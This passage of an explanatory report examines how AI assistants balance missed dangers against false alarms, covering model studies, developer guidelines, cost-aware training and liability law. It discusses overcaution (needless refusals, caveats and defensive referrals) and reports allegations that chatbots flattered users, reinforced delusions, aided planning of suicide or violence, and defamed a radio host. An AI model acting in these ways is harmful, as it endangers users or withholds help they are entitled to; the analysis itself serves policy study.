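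Chat-trained models vary in how strongly they prefer inaction. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 218 dilemmas, each worded in two ways so that doing nothing led to opposite outcomes. For example, a model might advise going ahead with surgery that is already scheduled, but advise against scheduling the same surgery when it isn't. The small Llama 3.1 model chose inaction both times in 49% of dilemmas, and the large one in 11%. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 6%, but chose action both times in 23%. These rates are inflated because the researchers selected dilemmas on which ethical theories disagree. On average, models chose inaction both times in 30% of the selected dilemmas, compared with about 17% of a random sample.

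For someone with a possible clot, doing nothing means staying at home, so a bias toward inaction leads to missed dangers. For someone with a suspicious text message or an unsigned lease, doing nothing means not clicking or not signing. That is the cautious choice, so the same bias may lead to false alarms. It could therefore make an assistant too relaxed about symptoms and too wary of contracts. None of these studies directly tested advice about such dangers.

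### What developers write down

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and use some of them in training. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic treats needless caution as a real harm, and criticises unnecessary caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms. Anthropic also wants Claude to point people to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the company that built the product instructs otherwise.

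Anthropic comes closest to a threshold when it discusses misuse. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to hurt others. As in the threshold formula, the acceptable probability falls as the harm rises. But this guidance is about when to refuse help that could be misused, not when to warn someone who may be in danger. The phrase "when life is at risk" also doesn't specify whether a 1% chance of a clot counts.

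OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Like a judge's comparison, this ranking doesn't show how much worse one answer is than another. It also ranks a confident false alarm and confident false reassurance equally. Later versions call for more care about uncertainty when the stakes are high, and for brief disclaimers on medical, legal and financial questions, but they don't quantify the stakes either.

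For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. One group of conversations tests whether a model sends people to emergency care when they need it and avoids doing so when they don't. Within a single conversation, the points determine how much each error affects the score.

The number of points attached to an error mostly stops mattering across conversations, because each conversation's score is a share of the points available in it. Suppose advice to call an ambulance is worth 10 of the 40 points in a conversation about a heart attack, and a needless referral loses 5 of the 20 points in one about a mild rash. Either error lowers its conversation's score by 25 percentage points, so the missed heart attack and the needless trip count equally. A developer who chose between two models by their average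 score would weight those errors 1:1, multiplied by the ratio of emergencies to minor complaints in the benchmark.

None of these documents gives a general figure for how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. A company might hesitate to publish one because a lawyer could quote it after the assistant misses a danger, but without one, neither users nor judges can tell how cautious the company means its assistant to be.

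### Training on stated costs

Developers can also train a model directly to account for the loss from each error. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this with six small models, using examples of correct decisions instead of comparisons between answers. They asked each model five times for the probability of an event and averaged the answers. They then wrote training examples in which the model kept that probability when given the loss from each error, and chose the action with the lower expected loss. They did not correct the probability itself, because they wanted to teach the model to act consistently with its own estimate.

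The same decision appeared in eight forms, including insurance, a bet and a statement of relative costs. The researchers kept some forms and five of the 20 subjects out of training to check that the models had learned the rule and not just the wording.

Before training, when the models had to answer without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. The improvement from training carried over well to new subjects but less well to unfamiliar kinds of payoff, where 16 to 43% of decisions were still inconsistent. Models trained to write out the calculation did best on familiar kinds of payoff, where the three strongest were inconsistent in fewer than 2% of decisions. But on entirely new kinds of payoff, three of the six did worse than they had before training when simply prompted to reason.

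The models also learned to detect when a cost was missing. In half of the test problems, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43% of problems. After training, the weakest model did so in 85% and the others in at least 93%.

Training the models to spot missing costs made them worse at deciding when nothing was missing, so Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues split the work between two trained copies of each model. One checked whether the problem was complete and passed complete problems to the other, which made the decision. Together, the two copies handled 88 to 99% of problems correctly for five of the six models.

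The cost ratios in training went no higher than 10:1, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could apply the 100:1 ratio that might be appropriate for a possible clot. Users also rarely state their costs, so a model trained this way would usually detect that it can't justify a decision. But the woman with the sore calf still needs advice tonight. If she can't supply the costs, the model needs a default ratio, which this training doesn't provide.

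## Who is held liable for a miss and for a false alarm

A developer deciding how cautious to make its assistant has to consider who might sue as well as what serves its users. Lawsuits come mostly from people who were harmed without a warning, and rarely from people who made a needless trip to hospital. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore want a much lower warning threshold than its users would choose, while one that fears only losing customers may want a higher one.

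### Negligence and the duty to warn

To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. The duty of care can include a duty to warn. Many American states, for example, make a supplier liable if it has reason to know that its product is dangerous, has no reason to think users will realise this, and doesn't take reasonable care to tell them.

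The American judge Learned Hand turned "reasonable care" into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the resulting loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

For a warning, P × L in Hand's test is the expected cost of silence, p × c_FN. If B includes the burden on people who heed a false alarm, it is (1 − p) × c_FP, and failing to warn is negligent when B is less than P × L. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the assistant should warn when the probability of danger is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. A court that applied the test perfectly would therefore reject a claim from a woman who turned out to have a clot if her risk was 2% when the assistant told her to rest her leg.

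Real courts may not be so exact. A court sees the one patient in 50 who had a clot, and in hindsight a 2% risk can look obvious. Because the court doesn't see the other 49, who would have gone to hospital for nothing, the burden of a warning can look like just the effort of typing one more sentence.

Those 49 people have little reason to sue. Each would have lost an evening and perhaps a few hundred dollars, far less than a lawsuit costs. Courts often refuse to compensate people for worry alone, or for financial loss without physical injury. The patients who waited longer because of these visits would never know that an assistant had caused the delay. A false alarm leads to a strong claim only when it does serious harm, as when someone stops taking a blood thinner because of a mistaken warning and has a stroke.

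### The developer's own threshold

Let a be the share of the cost of misses that the developer bears, through damages, legal fees or lost business, and b its share of the cost of false alarms. If R is the user's cost ratio, the developer's cheapest policy is to warn when:

p > b × c_FP / (b × c_FP + a × c_FN) = 1 / (1 + R × a/b)

Only the ratio of the two shares matters. The table shows the result when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

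| Developer's share of miss costs | Developer's share of false-alarm costs | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 33% |

A developer in the second row behaves as though a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If 10,000 users each have a 1% risk, warning them all causes 9,900 units of harm through false alarms, while warning none causes 2,000 through misses. But the developer bears only 99 units if it warns them and 1,000 if it doesn't, so warning them saves it 901 units and leaves its users 7,900 worse off.

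The developer probably bears less than half the cost of a miss. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records from New York State in 1984, estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. A user who got bad advice from a chatbot may be even less likely to sue, or to realise that the advice was bad. If so, liability may be too weak to make developers cautious enough. But a single well-publicised death can cost a company far more than the damages.

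In principle, a negligence rule should create less pressure to over-warn than the second row implies, because the developer pays nothing for a miss when the risk was below the proper threshold. But a small chance of legal error restores that pressure. If a jury would wrongly blame the developer for one in ten misses among users with a 1% risk, staying silent has an expected cost of 0.01 × 0.1 × 20, or 0.02 units per user. The developer's share of the expected false-alarm cost is only 0.01 units per user, so it still warns.

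A developer that is liable for neither error will probably do whatever keeps its customers. Suppose one user in 50 leaves after a false alarm, and only one in ten leaves after a miss, because most people who come to harm don't blame the assistant. Each miss then loses the company five times as many customers as each false alarm, so it keeps the most customers by warning only when the risk is above about 17%. It would reassure a user with a 10% risk, who should have been warned. If only one user in 1,000 left after a false alarm, the company's best threshold would be about 1%. Without liability, the threshold depends on what users notice and like, and preference training can already favour answers that agree with users.

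### Rules against warning too much

Some courts recognise that extra warnings have drawbacks. The classic statement is in the D.C. Circuit's *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products Company* (1988), an appeal about a fire on a building site in Virginia. Eugene Cotton was looking after propane heaters and left the valves open on used cylinders, which still held gas. The gas ignited and burned him severely. The label said the gas was flammable. Cotton argued that it should also have warned that the gas could explode and that an apparently empty cylinder might still contain some, and that it should have told users to close the valves and not to keep cylinders in unventilated spaces.

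A jury sided with Cotton, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeals court agreed. The judges wrote that, in hindsight, adding one more warning always seems to impose almost no burden. The main burden is on the reader's time and attention, and "each extra item dilutes the punch of every other item". They said a fair comparison would add every equally valuable warning to the label, along with the ones Cotton wanted.

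A developer could use this argument to defend an assistant that mentioned a blood clot but left out five less likely causes of a sore calf. The developer might not win, because Cotton also lost on other grounds. He knew that propane could burn him and had ignored an instruction to close the valves, so the judges doubted that a longer label would have helped. They also discussed earlier cases in which courts had let juries find a warning too weak. The argument is also only a defense for leaving a warning out, so nobody could use it to sue a company for including too many.

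The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricts warnings more directly. It ranks the risks on a drug's label by seriousness and likelihood, partly so that minor ones don't hide major ones, and it wants to exclude exaggerated or speculative risks that could put people off a useful medicine. Similarly, Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser say in *Efficient Warnings* that describing a product's dangers but not its benefits tends to nudge people away from it.

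In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court made it hard for a drug company to defend a missing warning by arguing that the FDA would have rejected it. More than 500 patients said Merck should have warned them that its osteoporosis drug Fosamax could cause a rare fracture of the thigh bone. Merck had proposed a warning about "stress fractures" in 2008, but the FDA rejected the wording. Merck argued that the agency would have rejected an adequate warning too. The court ruled that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told it that it would not approve one. A judge, not a jury, decides whether this happened. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether Merck had wrongly failed to warn the patients.

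Drug companies also find it easier to add a warning than to remove one. When new evidence links a drug to a risk, FDA rules let the company strengthen the label before the agency approves the change, and the company may face a lawsuit if it waits. Most other substantive label changes need approval first.

Pesticide makers have a stronger defence. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a man blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup, which he had used for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a cancer warning. The U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law barred the claim because Monsanto could not lawfully change the label on its own.

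The pesticide statute penalises both errors, since a label breaks the law if it omits a necessary warning or contains a false or misleading statement. But the preemption defence protects a company even if the regulator has misjudged the danger. This may be true of glyphosate, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified as a probable carcinogen in 2015. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies to try the same defence under similar laws on food and consumer products. A chatbot developer would struggle to use it, because no agency approves an assistant's individual answers.

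### Warning a possible victim

A threat of violence raises a different problem, because the person in danger is not the one asking for advice. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, killed a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. According to her parents, he had told his psychologist two months earlier that he intended to kill her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tatiana or her family.

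In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who judges a patient to be seriously dangerous, or should by professional standards, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The majority accepted that therapists often overpredict violence, but considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. The ruling let the victim's parents pursue their claim but did not find the therapists negligent.

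The majority tried to limit the pressure to over-warn by saying that hindsight alone could not prove negligence. Justice William Clark, dissenting, doubted that this would reassure therapists. He argued that few of the many patients who talk about violence commit it, so a therapist who could be sued for staying silent would usually protect himself when in doubt by warning someone or confining the patient. Clark cited an estimate that psychiatrists were already confining as many as 20 harmless people for each one who would become violent. He also predicted that patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, which would lead to more violence.

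Some evidence supports Clark's prediction. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that introduced such duties at different times and in different forms, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by 5%. Other changes in those states could explain part of the rise, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients avoided therapists or therapists turned away dangerous patients. Still, the estimate is a reason to count lost candour among the harms of a false alarm.

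### Penalties that dilute reports

Banks face a one-sided penalty much like the one therapists feared. American banks must report suspicious transfers, and can be fined for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting honest customers. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how such fines can make reports useless.

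Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering, and a bank's checks correctly classify 90% of both criminal and honest ones. Among transfers that look suspicious, 8.3% are then laundering, compared with 0.11% of the rest. Say a report costs the bank $100 to file, and investigators would uncover 5% of unreported laundering. The bank will file a report when:

probability of laundering × 5% × fine > $100

The bank will report a suspicious transfer if the fine is above $24,000. At about $1.8 million, it will start reporting innocent-looking transfers too. Reports then no longer help investigators choose which transfers to examine, because every transfer has one. In Takáts's model, prosecutions fall to the level expected if banks reported nothing, and society is worse off than with no fines, because banks have spent money on useless checks and paperwork.

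In the model, when laundering does more harm, the government has reason to investigate more, so an unreported case is more likely to come to light. If investigators uncovered 10% of unreported cases instead of 5%, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of about $0.9 million. The model therefore implies that the fine should fall as the harm rises.

American data partly fit the model. Fines by the main anti-laundering agency rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more reports each year in 1997–2000 and about 45,000 more each year in 2001–2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not a transaction was suspicious. But prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the terrorist attacks of 2001, and a few years of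 national totals aren't enough to separate these causes.

Stronger enforcement can, however, produce more useful warnings, at least when banks have been reporting too little. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities took further action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. An inspector can also examine how a bank reaches its decisions, whereas a fine for a missed case depends only on how that case turned out.

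Takáts draws a parallel with product warnings, which companies add for fear of lawsuits and customers learn to ignore. An assistant that advises nearly everyone to consult a professional may reflect the same incentive, but nobody has shown that fear of liability causes this habit.

### What liability does to doctors

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order a test or referral mainly to protect themselves from a lawsuit. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they did this. Doctors who want malpractice reform have a reason to exaggerate, so studies of what doctors actually do are better evidence.

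Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans in hospital with serious heart disease. In states that directly limited doctors' liability, spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty personnel could not sue over their treatment, although their families could. They found that inpatient spending was about 5% lower for patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health.

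Emergency care, which is closer to the case of the sore calf, gives weaker support. About two decades ago, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it much harder to sue emergency doctors. Daniel Waxman and colleagues reported in 2014 that the change did not reduce hospital admissions or the use of advanced scans in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%. Perhaps doctors still feared lawsuits, or had ordered the scans out of habit or concern for the patient.

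These effects are far smaller than a drop in the warning threshold from 4.8% to 0.1% would suggest. Insurers pay most malpractice damages, and doctors also care about their patients and their reputations. A developer may respond more strongly to liability, because its lawyers can influence one setting that applies to millions of conversations.

### Lawsuits against chatbot developers

The attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built industry-leading protections for young users.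 The report also mentions dozens of private suits, and earlier ones by Florida and British Columbia.

The states are relying on consumer-protection law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing known risks, and that they want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. The main complaints, which are unproven, concern missed dangers and answers that made a danger worse, not needless warnings. The sums at stake could be large. The suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

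Private suits over suicide also concern misses. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards. If both claims are true, the case would show that the number of warnings is a poor measure of safety, since an assistant can give a helpline number in one message and discourage the user from seeking help in the next.

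A Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the company was liable.

Defamation law is one of the few ways to penalise a false alarm, because a false accusation has an identifiable victim. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company because the journalist hadn't believed the claim, ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong, and Walters could not show that he was entitled to damages. A business might have a better case if an assistant called its genuine message a scam and it could prove it had lost customers. Even so, the ruling suggests that general disclaimers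 can protect a developer when an assistant raises a false alarm about somebody.

### Calling the police or a parent

Developers now face a version of the *Tarasoff* problem, because people sometimes describe violent plans to chatbots. American common law traditionally requires someone to warn of another person's conduct only if he has a special relationship with that person or the victim. A therapist has such a relationship with a patient, but whether a company has one with a user it has never met is a much newer question.

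OpenAI changed its rules for reporting users to the police after a miss. In June 2025 it banned the account of the person who later carried out the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. After the attack, the company said that it would report the same account under its revised rules. The change may well be right, but people reported needlessly are much less visible than a victim's family, who can point to a report that the company never made.

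Such reports are hard to make accurately because so few users are dangerous. If 100 of 100 million users are planning an attack, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will report about 90 dangerous people and 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be justified. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but they would have to read thousands of private conversations. Wrongly sending an armed officer to someone's door is also much more serious than needlessly advising them to see a doctor.

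Alerting a parent is usually less drastic. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said it would notify parents if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress. It acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms but said it preferred these to staying silent. That is reasonable for most families, but the balance of harms is very different for a teenager whose parent is violent or would punish her for what she wrote. She may also stop confiding in the assistant, as Clark feared patients would with therapists.

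### Chatbot laws, medical devices and the EU

Since January 2026, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has required operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring the user to a crisis service. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but they don't have to find out how many users needed one. A similar New York law requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and the state's attorney general enforces it. Both laws penalise operators for misses but not for needless referrals.

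Illinois took a different approach in 2025 by prohibiting companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law applies to unlicensed therapy whether the advice is too alarming or too reassuring. A cautious developer might respond by having its assistant decline to discuss a user's distress, but the assistant can then miss a real danger.

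American rules on medical devices can penalise both errors. Before authorising a program that diagnoses disease, the FDA normally looks at how often it misses sick people and how often it flags healthy ones. In 2018 the agency authorised a program for detecting diabetic eye disease. The targets in its trial were a detection rate above 85% and a false-alarm rate below 17.5%, and the program achieved about 87% and 9%. The developer could not have met both targets just by making the program flag more people.

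General assistants largely avoid this kind of test. Whether the FDA treats software as a device depends mainly on its intended use, and OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. That exemption doesn't cover advice to patients, so intended use matters more for a consumer product. Referring users to a doctor helps a company argue that its assistant doesn't replace one, which gives the company another incentive to have it recommend an appointment.

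The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they took reasonable care. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either once the claimant shows it is likely. It is uncertain how far the directive covers an assistant's advice, because it does not treat information itself as a product.

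The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient might have a claim if a faulty assistant missed a blood clot, or if its false alarm led to a harmful operation. Most needless warnings, though, lead only to lost time, expense and ordinary worry, which the directive doesn't cover. A tenant whom the assistant failed to warn about a penalty clause would have no claim under the directive either, nor would someone who lost her savings to a scam it missed. The assistant's developer could therefore face strong pressure to make it warn about symptoms but very little to make it warn about contracts.

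### Blame for false alarms

Outside the courts, people who raise a false alarm can also suffer for it. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including local policymakers, AI researchers and legal experts. Participants were reluctant to warn of unlikely disasters because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources. In one study, people imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly new virus would emerge. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to warn the public averaged 5.25 if they could stay anonymous and 4.56 if they couldn't.

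Their fear was justified, because people thought a warning was less reasonable when the danger did not occur, even though the evidence at the time was the same. A sample of judges and lawyers shared this bias. Someone who warns even when the danger is unlikely will usually look wrong afterwards, so public blame discourages warnings about rare dangers. In a lawsuit over a missed danger, the same bias makes the failure to warn look less reasonable than it was.

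The studies concerned warnings to a whole society, where a false alarm can waste billions. A user whose scan is clear after an assistant's warning may feel relieved and blame nobody. But a company whose assistant becomes known for warning of cancer whenever someone has a headache can lose customers and attract ridicule, which gives it some reason to avoid false alarms even if nobody sues. Stating the probability should help the company, since Caviola and colleagues also found that people blamed a mistaken warner less if she had said the danger was unlikely.

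### Reforms

Takáts proposes a safe harbour for banks, under which those with a good record of reporting would be free from fines for a time. Lawmakers could offer AI developers something similar. A company would publish its warning threshold and submit to regular audits of its assistant's calibration. If it kept to the threshold, it would not be liable for a miss when the assistant had put the risk below that threshold. This would remove the reason to warn a user who faces a 1% risk when the right threshold is 4.8%.

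Calibration alone would be a poor condition for such protection. If a danger is real for 200 of 10,000 users, an assistant that tells all of them the risk is 2% is perfectly calibrated. Because 2% is below the 4.8% threshold, it would miss all 200 dangers and still qualify for immunity. The audit would also have to measure how well the assistant distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones, and whether it understates the risk for particular groups. Auditors would need to know how cases ended, which developers rarely find out. They might get outcomes for symptoms from clinics that agree to follow up a sample of users, but outcomes for leases would be much harder to get.

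Someone would also have to approve the threshold. If companies chose their own, one could publish a threshold of 50% and claim protection for nearly all its misses. A regulator could set a range for each kind of danger, much as the EPA decides what belongs on a pesticide label. But it would then share the blame for every miss its range allowed. The regulator would also have to let users ask for more or less caution than the default.

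Another option is to charge developers a fee for each warning. Takáts suggests charging banks for each report they file, because every additional report makes the others less useful. If a developer bears half the cost of misses and 1% of the cost of false alarms, a fee equal to 47% of the harm of a false alarm would return it to the 4.8% threshold. If that harm were $646, the average American patient's bill for an emergency visit, the fee would be about $300 for each person the assistant sent to hospital. A company whose assistant sent a million people a week would owe about $300 million each week, and might well stop answering medical questions.

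Takáts suggests returning the fees to the banks so that the industry pays nothing overall. A regulator could do this for assistants by dividing the money among developers according to how many medical questions each answers. A developer that warned at the average rate would break even, and one that warned more often would lose money to those that warned less. But a developer whose users were sicker than average would also lose money, unless the regulator adjusted for the risks those users described.

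It would be simpler to cut the developer's liability for misses to match its small share of false-alarm costs. If the developer bore 1% of each, its threshold would again be 4.8%. But it would have little financial reason to build a better assistant, because 99% of the benefit would go to other people. Fines for banks pose the same dilemma, since they have to be large enough to make banks check transfers but small enough that banks don't report them all.

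Compensation can also come from a fund instead of a lawsuit. Since the 1980s, the United States has taxed each dose of certain vaccines to pay people they injure, who don't have to prove negligence. A similar fund for AI advice could pay the woman whose clot the assistant missed when her risk was 2%, even though its advice was reasonable. If developers' contributions depended on their audited rates of both misses and false alarms, the fund could compensate her without rewarding a company for sending everyone else to hospital.
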